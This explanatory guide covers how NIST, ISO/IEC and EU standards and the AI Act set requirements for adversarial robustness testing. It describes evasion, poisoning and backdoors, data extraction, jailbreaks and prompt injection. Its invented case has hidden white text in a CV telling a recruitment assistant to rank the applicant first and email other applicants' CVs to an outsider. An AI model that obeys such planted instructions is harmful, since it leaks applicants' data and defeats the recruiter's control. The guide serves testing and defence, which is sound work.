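# Standards for testing the robustness of AI systems: what NIST, ISO and ENISA specify for adversarial evaluation

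## What a robustness standard is, and how specific it can be

Robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps performing correctly when its inputs or surroundings change, whether by accident or through an attack. Adversarial evaluation means attacking a system to measure how often the attack works and how much effort it takes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers were fooling simple spam filters by 2004 and had found an effective way to fool neural networks by 2013. Later teams made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, and misled face recognition with a printed pair of glasses frames.

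Laws increasingly require AI systems to withstand attacks of this sort, and refer developers to standards and guidance for the details. These documents differ in who writes them, what they cost and, above all, how much they leave the tester to decide.

### The bodies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops tests, measurement methods and guidance, and publishes them free of charge. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2) describes its guidance as voluntary and without the force of law. The report does not recommend how much risk to accept, stating that this depends too heavily on the application.

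The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish their information technology standards, so the titles begin with "ISO/IEC". They sell most of these standards. ISO (2023) charges 135 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on using formal methods (mathematical proof) to assess the robustness of neural networks.

In Europe, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart (CENELEC) do the corresponding work. They are responsible for the standards that support the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023) says that their Joint Technical Committee 13 deals with cybersecurity in general and Joint Technical Committee 21 with AI. Both committees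 can adopt ISO and IEC texts as European standards under standing agreements.

The European text closest to adversarial evaluation is still a draft: CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), on the cybersecurity of AI systems, which Joint Technical Committee 21 released for comment in May 2026. If it becomes a European Standard, the national members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt it unchanged as a national standard. iTeh's catalogue entry for *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the draft from 149.80 euros. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission for more openness in how AI standards are drafted (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

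ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes guidance and does not write standards. Bezombes and colleagues wrote their survey for ENISA, and the survey is for information only, according to its legal notice. The agency's role may grow, because in January 2026 the European Commission proposed that it develop technical specifications where no standards exist to meet the needs of legislation. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC urged the Commission to keep such specifications as a last resort in *CEN and CENELEC respond to the Commission Proposal for a Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The proposal was still going through the legislature in the summer of 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence*.

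### Standards, reports, frameworks and guidance

The 2021 edition of the ISO/IEC drafting rules defines a standard as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body, and gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. This is narrower than common usage, which often applies the word to all of these documents. An assessor can check a standard's requirements, which are objectively verifiable criteria that an organisation must meet without deviation to claim conformity. Requirements use the verb "shall". Recommendations use "should", and an organisation can ignore all of them and still conform. A tester therefore has to check which verb a standard uses. A provider that skips evasion testing fails to conform if the standard says it "shall" test against evasion, but not if the standard says it "should".

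The same rules forbid committees from writing requirements that nobody can verify. They explicitly ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong", and "sufficiently robust" would be unacceptable for the same reason.

An International Standard may contain few requirements, because ISO includes codes of practice and guideline standards in that category, alongside test methods. ISO issues a Technical Specification, which may contain requirements, when the technology is still developing or agreement on a full standard is not yet possible. A Technical Report collects information, such as survey results or an account of the state of the art, and the drafting rules bar it from containing requirements or recommendations. CEN and CENELEC are preparing a Technical Report to explain how the AI Act standards fit together. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the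 EU AI Act*, that report contains neither guidance nor requirements.

A framework gives structure to an organisation's work. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, for example, sets out what an organisation should attend to when it manages the risks of AI, but leaves the organisation to decide how. Vassilev and colleagues take their concepts of security, resilience and robustness from this framework. Guidance offers explanation and advice. It can go into more technical detail than a standard, as the NIST report on attacks does, but an assessor cannot certify anything against it.

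None of these documents is binding on its own, but a law or contract can make one binding by referring to it.

### Accident and attack

An image classifier can fail because a scanner adds random noise or because an attacker adds noise chosen to cause an error, and these failures require different tests. Suppose that one in every thousand small alterations to a particular scan changes the classifier's answer. Random noise will then cause an error on that scan 0.1% of the time, which many hospitals might accept. But an attacker who can try 5,000 independent random alterations will find a harmful one with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. An attacker who knows the classifier's parameters can calculate which alterations to try instead of guessing. Testing for accidents estimates the average error rate over likely disturbances, while adversarial testing searches for the worst disturbance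 an attacker could produce, so a good average result is weak evidence about the worst case.

How hard the tester should search depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and look at the answers. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as more practical, and white-box attacks as useful chiefly for testing a system against the worst possible adversary. A test result without a threat model is nearly meaningless, because a system that resists black-box attacks can still fail against white-box ones.

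Four families of attack recur in the standards and guidance.

- **Evasion.** The attacker alters an input at the time of use so that a trained model errs. The altered input is an adversarial example, and the change may be too small for a person to notice. Real attackers are often cruder than that: among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring.
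- **Poisoning.** The attacker tampers with the training data, or with a pre-trained component, so that the resulting model misbehaves. In one variety, the backdoor, the model works normally until it meets a pattern that the attacker has chosen. Ordinary accuracy tests can easily miss it.
- **Confidentiality attacks.** The attacker extracts training data, model parameters or hidden instructions from a system. Ordinary access can be enough, for instance to infer whether one person's record was in the training data. NIST's authors file these attacks under "privacy".
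- **Prompt injection.** The attacker plants instructions in a language model's input, either directly or through a document that the model reads, to change its behaviour. The weakness arises because the operator's instructions and the outsider's document reach the model as one run of text.

The official scope of the draft European standard covers most of these threats. The Finnish notice, SFS's *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026), lists data poisoning and model poisoning, and the German entry from DIN adds adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The scope does not name prompt injection, so someone reading only it would have to count such attacks among inputs designed to make the model err.

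### Two systems to test

Two invented systems will serve as examples. One classifies chest X-rays by whether they show a suspected tumour. The other is a recruitment assistant, built on a language model, that reads CVs and covering letters, ranks the applicants and can send e-mail. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply in both medical devices and employment.

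A clinic might attack the classifier to make an insurer pay for unnecessary treatment. In this attack, called evasion, someone at the clinic changes the pixels of a healthy patient's X-ray too slightly for a radiologist to see, and the classifier reports a tumour. The threat model has to specify whether the clinic has a copy of the classifier to use in calculating those changes, or can only submit images and see the classifier's outputs.

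An applicant can attack the recruitment assistant without any mathematics by adding a line of white text on a white background to their CV. The text instructs the assistant to put this applicant first and to forward the other applicants' CVs to an outside address. The recruiter sees nothing odd, but the assistant reads the hidden text with the rest of the CV and, if the attack works, follows it. In slides for a NIST event, Vassilev sketches a similar business system, with a language model connected to documents, databases and e-mail generation, and treats these connections as places to attack.

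The two systems also need different measurements. A tester can measure how much each pixel of an X-ray has changed. There is no comparable measure for text added to a CV, where one short line may do more harm than a page, so a test of the assistant has to count how often attacks succeed.

### Four levels of detail

A document can cover an attack at four levels of detail. It may (1) name the attack, (2) require a test for it, (3) prescribe the test procedure, or (4) set the pass mark. To show the differences, here is an imaginary clause for the X-ray classifier written at each level, with invented figures.

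At level 1 the clause reads:

> Threats to an image classifier include evasion, in which an attacker alters an image so that the classifier errs.

This clause only gives information, so a provider (in the AI Act, roughly the organisation that develops the system and markets it under its own name) can agree with it and do nothing. It can still help a tester who is listing attacks, because they will be less likely to forget this one.

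At level 2 a duty appears:

> The provider shall test the classifier against evasion and shall record the results.

An assessor can now check whether a test took place, but the provider still chooses the test. One provider might allow the attacker to change each pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range and make a single attempt per image. Another might allow 8/255 and a hundred rounds of improvement. Both would meet the clause. Even if they tested the same classifier, the first might report that it classified 90% of images correctly under attack and the second 30%. A hospital comparing the two reports could mistake this difference in testing for a difference in robustness.

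Level 3 takes that choice away:

> The provider shall draw 1,000 images at random from the test set and attack each by projected gradient descent, with 100 steps and 10 random starts, using the classifier's own parameters and changing no pixel by more than 4/255 of the brightness range. The provider shall report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly.

Projected gradient descent is a standard white-box attack. It changes the image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds the limit, which is called the perturbation budget and often written ε. The share that the provider reports is called the robust accuracy. Two laboratories that follow this clause should get similar figures for the same classifier. But a classifier with a robust accuracy of 12% satisfies the clause as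 well as one with 92%, because the clause only requires the provider to report the figure honestly.

At level 4 the clause keeps all of that wording and gains one sentence:

> The robust accuracy shall be at least 80%.

Now a system can fail.

The ISO/IEC drafting rules allow a standard to leave values to the supplier, provided that it specifies how the supplier is to measure and state them. This amounts to level 3, a prescribed procedure without a pass mark. The rules do not allow this for health and safety requirements. A missed tumour is a matter of health, so a committee writing a standard for X-ray classifiers would need to justify stopping at level 3 instead of moving to level 4.

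A standard that sets a pass mark without a procedure is worse than one that sets a procedure without a pass mark. If it requires only that "robust accuracy shall be at least 80%", a provider can pass by choosing a weak attack. A committee must also agree on what to measure before it can prescribe a procedure, and in 2023 Bezombes and colleagues found that existing standards did not seem to address metrics for robustness.

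Standards outside AI also separate these levels. *ISO/IEC 17007-ed.2.0* (mystandards.biz, 2026), a catalogue description of guidance on writing documents for conformity assessment, lists product requirements, test methods and rules for assessing conformity as different kinds of content.

The scale measures how detailed a text is, not whether it is binding. If every "shall" in the level 3 clause were changed to "should", the procedure would be just as precise, but nobody would have to follow it. A voluntary NIST publication could in principle be at level 3 while a binding text is at level 2. A tester may well need the binding text to know what is required and the NIST publication to know how to do it.

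A more specific standard is not always better. A clause that prescribes a single attack for every product gives providers a reason to defend against that attack and neglect the rest. Vassilev and colleagues report that one research team broke 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test.

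## Find out which documents carry legal weight

A tester in Europe should start with the EU AI Act, because it determines which standards have legal effect there and how strong that effect is. The Act is binding but contains little detail about testing.

### What Article 15 requires

Only high-risk AI systems have to meet the Act's requirements on robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes two ways a system can become high-risk. It can be a product covered by EU product law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product (Annex I of the Act). Or it can pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in an area such as employment (Annex III). The X-ray classifier would be high-risk under Annex I and the recruitment assistant under Annex III, so they have different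 deadlines.

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The Act does not define "consistent". Nolte and colleagues point out that researchers often measure variability as the variance of a score over time, so a provider could measure the classifier's robust accuracy every month and report how much it fluctuates. Deciding how much fluctuation is acceptable would still require judgement.

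Paragraph 4 covers robustness. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, and may use backups or fail-safe plans. If the system continues to learn after release, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

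Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires the system to withstand unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider must have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve AI-specific threats: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

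Paragraph 5 lists threats that call for safeguards, but contains no attack procedure, perturbation budget or maximum success rate. The Act's general duty to test high-risk systems is in Article 9, on risk management. Together the two articles reach about level 2 on the four-level scale, because the provider must test and knows which attacks to consider, but chooses the test. The words "where appropriate" leave further room for argument. A provider that trained its classifier from scratch can reasonably ignore attacks on pre-trained components. It would be much harder to justify ignoring adversarial examples because no clinic has yet been caught using one.

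"Model flaws" is the least clear item on the list. Nolte and colleagues found no established equivalent of the term in machine-learning research. In ordinary software a flaw is usually a programmer's mistake, but the other attacks on the list work against models that function normally. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading the term as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This reading fits the paragraph but doesn't add anything to test.

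The general rule in paragraph 5 covers prompt injection, although the list omits it. An applicant whose hidden text makes the assistant forward other people's CVs has altered the assistant's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability. Nolte and colleagues also regard the list as open-ended. They propose treating a vulnerability as AI-specific if it would disappear were the AI model replaced by fixed, human-written rules.

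Their test gives a mixed result for the recruitment assistant. A program that merely counted keywords would ignore a hidden instruction to forward CVs, so that vulnerability is AI-specific. But an applicant could still raise their ranking in that program by hiding the job advertisement's keywords in white text. The provider must address both tricks under the general rule, though only the first clearly triggers the more detailed duty to address AI-specific attacks.

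The Act may eventually lead to common measurements, because paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking authorities. The paragraph mentions accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but not cybersecurity. Since the Act covers attacks under cybersecurity, a benchmark for adversarial attacks would probably have to count as one of these other metrics.

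The choice of metric can change the result considerably. Suppose a classifier correctly labels all 1,000 X-rays in a test set, 50 of which show tumours. An attack that hides all 50 tumours lowers its accuracy only to 95%, but lowers the share of tumours it finds to zero. Nolte and colleagues warn that providers could choose whichever metric makes a system look most robust, and call for research into this "robustness hacking".

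### How the Act separates accidents from attacks

Nolte and colleagues argue that the Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than researchers do. They read robustness in paragraph 4 as resilience to unintentional causes, and cybersecurity in paragraph 5 as covering resistance to deliberate attacks. On this reading, most of what researchers call adversarial robustness falls under cybersecurity in the Act.

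The drafting history supports them. An EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines placed resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety". The Commission's first draft of the AI Act moved it to cybersecurity. Recital 27 of the final Act still places it under robustness, but recitals explain a law and do not bind anyone.

On this reading, if a classifier wrongly reports a tumour in a healthy patient's X-ray because the hospital's new X-ray machine produces slightly different contrast, the cause is accidental and paragraph 4 applies. If someone has altered the pixels to defraud an insurer, paragraph 5 applies. The two faulty images could be identical, so an assessor needs to know what caused an error before deciding which paragraph is relevant. Planning a test is easier because the tester chooses the cause. Simulated changes of scanner provide evidence about paragraph 4, and projected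 gradient descent provides evidence about paragraph 5.

Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties", which may not include every clinic that commits this fraud. If the insurer runs the classifier on images that clinics send in, a dishonest clinic is a third party, so paragraph 5 applies. But if the clinic runs the classifier itself, it is an authorised user. Its fraud is deliberate, so it falls outside paragraph 4 as Nolte and colleagues read it, and it may also fall outside paragraph 5. One could argue that users lose their authorisation by tampering with the input, but the Act contains no such rule. A careful tester would still include authorised users among the attackers, since the harm is the same.

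Nolte and colleagues also compare how strict the two duties are. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks, which suggests that the robustness duty is stricter. They think this may be because a provider has more control over faults in its own system than over criminals. The classifier's provider would then have to protect more against a new X-ray machine than against a fraudulent clinic. However, three extra words are weak evidence for a stricter duty. The difference may also be small in practice, because both duties depend on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the Act allows some remaining risk in both cases.

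Article 15 applies to whole systems, whereas researchers usually test models. Because paragraph 5 mentions training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model, Nolte and colleagues also argue that the provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results. The provider of the recruitment assistant would need to test the complete system as well. The program that extracts text from a CV, the language model and the e-mail tool might each pass a separate test, but a hidden instruction could still travel through all three and cause a leak.

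The Commission's request to the standards bodies lists robustness and cybersecurity as separate items, with robustness covering paragraph 4 and cybersecurity covering paragraph 5. A tester looking for rules on adversarial attacks should therefore look first in the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, rather than the one with "robustness" in its title.

### How a European standard gains legal effect

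A provider may choose how to show that its system meets Article 15, but a harmonised standard makes this easier. Under Article 40, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. According to the European Commission's FAQ, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the system has to disprove its conformity.

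A standard creates this presumption only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. The Commission first requests the standard, and CEN and CENELEC draft and publish it. The Commission then checks the published text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it. Until then, a provider can follow the standard and use the results as evidence, but the authority does not have to presume that the system complies.

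The current request is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2025) of 23 June 2025, which replaced one from 2023. It requests standards in ten areas and requires them to include testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and practical methods for assessing compliance. That would bring the standards to level 3, and perhaps level 4. But the requirement applies only "where applicable", so the committees can decide that a particular attack is unsuited to a prescribed test.

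The request also requires standards to reflect the state of the art, which the European Commission defines as what practitioners accept as good practice. That does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. Attackers can use such research, so a standard could fully meet the request and still omit the newest attacks.

The request also requires an annex, Annex Z, which links each clause of a standard to the legal requirement it supports. If the standard covers a requirement only partly, the annex must list what is missing. An assessor should read this annex first. If a cybersecurity standard covered evasion and poisoning but left out confidentiality attacks, a provider that followed every clause would gain no presumption of compliance for confidentiality attacks and would have to prove that compliance separately.

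CEN and CENELEC did not meet the deadline of 31 August 2025, which was only ten weeks after the request. By October 2026 one harmonised standard was available, EN 18286, which specifies a quality management system, meaning the procedures by which a provider organises its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. So for the three months in between, the standard was finished but gave no presumption of conformity.

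EN 18286 does not specify how robust a system must be. A provider could follow it completely, with well-documented procedures, and still have a classifier that fails under the weakest attack. There can be no presumption of conformity with Article 15 until the robustness and cybersecurity standards are available. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is due less than seven weeks before the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, and the Commission would still have to assess the text before citing it.

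### Other ways to show compliance

A provider can also use a cybersecurity certificate. Under Article 42(2), on the European Commission's *Article 42* page, a system certified under an EU scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if the Official Journal cites the scheme. The presumption covers only what the certificate covers. If the certifier examined the recruitment assistant's login page and encryption but didn't test prompt injection, the certificate is no evidence that the assistant can resist it.

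Nolte and colleagues also point out that the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the basis for the certification schemes, defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include accidents, while the AI Act treats accidents as a matter of robustness. A certificate might therefore cover both accidents and attacks but create a presumption of conformity only for attacks.

In July 2026 the EU added a third paragraph to Article 42 of the AI Act, for products that also come under the Cyber Resilience Act, its general law on the security of hardware and software. Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces the conditions, which are that the product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities must both meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements. The AI Act then deems the system to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The system must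 still meet the robustness and accuracy requirements separately.

This could become an important shortcut, because it does not depend on prEN 18282. In ordinary legal usage, "deemed" is also stronger than "presumed", because an authority can rebut a presumption but usually has to accept what the law deems to be so. The risk is that a manufacturer meets a set of general security requirements without ever testing the AI model by attacking it. The European Commission's *Recital 77* page states that the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the AI system, but a recital only guides interpretation and does not create a duty of its own.

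The shortcut does not apply to the X-ray classifier, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. It may apply to the recruitment assistant if the provider sells the assistant as a software product.

If standards fail to appear, the Commission can write its own rules, called common specifications. The European Commission's *Article 41* page sets out two conditions for doing so. The first is met if the standards bodies miss their deadline, which they have. The second is that no relevant standard has been cited in the Official Journal and the Commission does not expect a citation within a reasonable period. The Commission would find it difficult to argue that this second condition is met for cybersecurity, because prEN 18282 is due in January 2027.

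Common specifications would create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution and show that it is at least equivalent. If a common specification prescribed 100 steps of projected gradient descent for image classifiers, a provider that preferred another attack would have to show that its test was no weaker.

### When the duties begin

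The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III, such as the recruitment assistant, and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, such as the X-ray classifier. The recitals list the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities among the reasons for the delay.

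Accounts of the amendment give different adoption dates. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July. In a footnote, the European Union also records the Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June.

A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a classifier before 2 August 2028 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting Article 15, as long as it does not significantly change the design. An assessor will therefore need to know when the first unit went on sale and what has changed since. Retraining on new scans could be a difficult case, because the amendment does not specify whether it counts as a change of design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, so a public hospital could not rely on this exemption after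 that date.

The requirements for the X-ray classifier could also become lighter. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify cases where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit parts of the AI Act, including Article 15, in those cases. Medical-device law is one candidate. The obligation to withstand attacks will probably remain in one law or the other, but a provider planning its tests now cannot yet be certain which law an assessor will apply.

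### General-purpose models

Another company may have developed the language model behind the recruitment assistant. The AI Act has separate rules for such general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes this risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

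Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to carry out and document adversarial testing, which can include red teaming by its own staff or by outsiders. This is the Act's most explicit requirement to attack an AI model. The Act places this testing under model evaluation, in point (a) of Article 55(1), to find and reduce systemic risks. Cybersecurity protection is a separate duty in point (d), although Nolte and colleagues discuss adversarial testing as part of it. A developer could therefore focus its red teaming on whether the model helps people make weapons and pay little attention to whether a hidden line in a CV can change what the model does.

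These models must have "adequate" cybersecurity protection, whereas high-risk systems need an "appropriate" level. Nolte and colleagues note that the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use a single word for both, which suggests that the difference is an accident of the English text rather than a sign of a lower standard. They also found no requirement for general-purpose models to withstand accidental changes, such as noisy or unfamiliar data.

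The Commission has not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Developers can instead follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission has endorsed. Its chapter on safety and security commits signatories to evaluate their models for systemic risks with state-of-the-art methods, such as red teaming. Signatories also agree to test whether their safeguards can be circumvented and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators. The Code leaves developers to choose the attacks and define the acceptable level of risk, so it belongs at level 2.

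Following the Code has a weaker legal effect than following a harmonised standard. Developers may rely on the Code to show compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate. But codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", in the words of the 2026 amendment, so the developer still bears the burden of proof.

The provider of the recruitment assistant cannot rely only on the model developer's tests, because it has its own duty under Article 15 and the developer has probably never seen the assistant's e-mail tool. Article 25, as amended, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. A tester who needs to know the model's previous failures, or wants more access than ordinary customers have, should check this agreement before settling the threat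 model.

### Whether regulators "accept" NIST, ISO and ENISA documents

Suppliers sometimes reassure customers that regulators "accept" documents from NIST, ISO and ENISA. This can mean that the law presumes a company complies if it follows the document, that the law gives the company a defence in court, or only that an official has recommended the document. The only way to find out which is to look for the legal provision that names the document.

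The clearest American example is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (Texas Legislature, *H.B. No. 149*), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as unlawful discrimination, and does not require systems to be robust. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes two defences for an organisation that the state's attorney general sues.

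An organisation can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, including adversarial testing or red teaming. The law sets no minimum standard for the test, but a test that misses the violation gives no defence, so organisations have a reason to test thoroughly.

The other defence is for an organisation that substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework for systems that generate content. Following "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework for AI systems" also qualifies. The defence gives a NIST document legal effect, but it covers risk management in general and does not name NIST's report on attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The X-ray classifier generates no content, so its provider would probably have to rely on the alternative framework option.

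As first enacted, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 named both NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company that followed one of them had a defence if it also found its violation, for instance through adversarial testing, and corrected it. The state has since postponed and amended the law, so a provider should check the current text before relying on that defence.

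For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration has a procedure closer to the European one. It formally recognises individual standards, and a manufacturer can declare conformity with a recognised standard to support part of its application. The agency lists these standards in a public database, so the manufacturer can check whether a given standard is recognised for the X-ray classifier.

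In the EU, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission says in its FAQ that the standard helps organisations to manage AI, but that "its goals and definitions are not aligned with the quality management system" the Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a separate standard, EN 18286, which companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may find easier to implement.

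ISO and IEC texts can still gain legal effect in Europe if CEN and CENELEC adopt them. The Commission's request allows this only if the text is compatible with the AI Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions. This condition could be an obstacle for robustness standards in particular, because the Act treats attacks as a cybersecurity matter. An ISO/IEC standard that uses "robustness" for both accidents and attacks would need at least an explanation in Annex Z.

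A provider that follows ENISA's guidance on AI does not gain a presumption of conformity. ENISA has more influence through certification, because it drafts the schemes under the Cybersecurity Act. If the Commission adopted a scheme that covered attacks on AI models and cited it in the Official Journal, a certificate under that scheme would count towards compliance with Article 15.

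## List the attacks to be tested

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2) is a good starting point for the list of attacks because it is free, covers both example systems and gives most attacks a number. NIST released the current edition in March 2025 and planned to update it yearly, but no newer edition has appeared. Testers therefore have to look elsewhere for attacks discovered since then.

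### How the NIST taxonomy works

Vassilev and colleagues divide AI systems into predictive and generative ones. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as the X-ray classifier does. Generative AI produces content, as the recruitment assistant's language model does. A generative model can also do a predictive job, such as ranking applicants, so anyone testing the assistant needs both halves of the taxonomy.

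Within each half, the taxonomy sorts attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants, what the attacker controls and what the attacker knows.

**Stage.** Poisoning happens during training. Evasion, prompt injection and most confidentiality attacks happen after the system is in use.

An attacker's goal may be to stop others from using the system (availability), make it produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker (integrity), or extract information (privacy). Generative systems add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on a model's outputs. A prompt that does this is called a jailbreak.

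**Capability.** For predictive systems, the attacker may control the training data, the model, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, or may only be able to submit queries. An attacker who supplies training data may or may not be able to choose the labels. For generative systems, the attacker may have "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read. Job applicants, for example, have resource control over their own CVs. Capability is the most useful criterion for shortening the list, because a tester can often show that an attacker lacks a particular capability.

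**Knowledge.** Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. The attacker knows, for example, the model's architecture but not its parameters. An attacker who knows little about the model can still attack it effectively. Recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, calculate adversarial examples against it, and submit them to the real system, where they often work too.

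Each type of attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. The index lists 15 identifiers for predictive AI and 13 for generative AI, with five appearing in both lists. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) gives several reasons for introducing them, including that they let people refer to attacks precisely and let products check compliance automatically.

The identifiers are not always precise. Model poisoning is .011 if the attacker wants to disrupt the system, .026 if the attacker wants to corrupt its outputs and .051 if the attacker gets in through a supplier. Prompt injection has only one identifier, .018, which appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. A test record that reads "NISTAML.018: passed" could therefore mean that the assistant kept the other applicants' CVs secret, or only that it kept working.

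The index also has gaps. The identifiers .016 and .017, for injected instructions that block or slow a system, appear only in the body of the report. Model extraction (working out a model's parameters or architecture from its answers) is missing from the generative AI half of the index, although the body discusses it in that context. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report has also carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins. A tester who uses the index to find attacks should therefore check them against the body.

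### Why a defence is no reason to skip an attack

It is tempting to cross out an attack because the system already has a defence against it. The record of such defences is poor. For evasion, Vassilev and colleagues identify three kinds that have held up, all with drawbacks:

- **Adversarial training** adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. It is expensive and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.
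- **Randomised smoothing** classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. It gives a mathematical guarantee, but typically only for some of the inputs. The guarantee also concerns the overall size of a change (its Euclidean length), so it does not directly answer a test that limits the change to each pixel.
- **Formal verification** proves that no permitted change alters the answer, but it is too slow for large networks.

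Detecting adversarial examples is no easier than resisting them. Researchers have bypassed ten detection methods, and later theoretical work found that detecting altered inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly.

Defences against the other families of attack are also partial. Most backdoor defences assume an image classifier and a fixed trigger pattern, so a trigger that changes from image to image may get past them. Training with differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the model. This protects against membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) but gives no guarantee against model extraction.

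No known defence stops every prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume an attack will sometimes succeed and limit what the model can do when it does. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Passing a test therefore doesn't prove that no attack exists. Testing is still worthwhile because such a prompt may be very hard to find. It can close off many routes and make an attack take more effort than most attackers will put in.

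### From a list of attacks to a standard

Vassilev and colleagues describe their taxonomy as "meant to inform other standards and future practice guides". It contains no requirements and is not a test method, although Vassilev calls it "a foundational standard" in slides. For instance, the report describes projected gradient descent without fixing a perturbation budget or the number of steps or images. It also names ready-made tools, such as AgentDojo, which tests whether prompt injection can hijack an AI agent, but gives no procedure for using them and no target result. Vassilev and colleagues complain that research results are "routinely incomparable" for lack of reliable benchmarks.

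Its influence in Europe may be limited. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft of prEN 18282, bases its definition of data poisoning on a draft of ISO/IEC 27090.

ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), was published on 14 October 2026, according to its catalogue entry. It is categorised as an International Standard, but its official scope covers only information about the consequences of attacks and descriptions of how to detect and mitigate them, which puts it at level 1.

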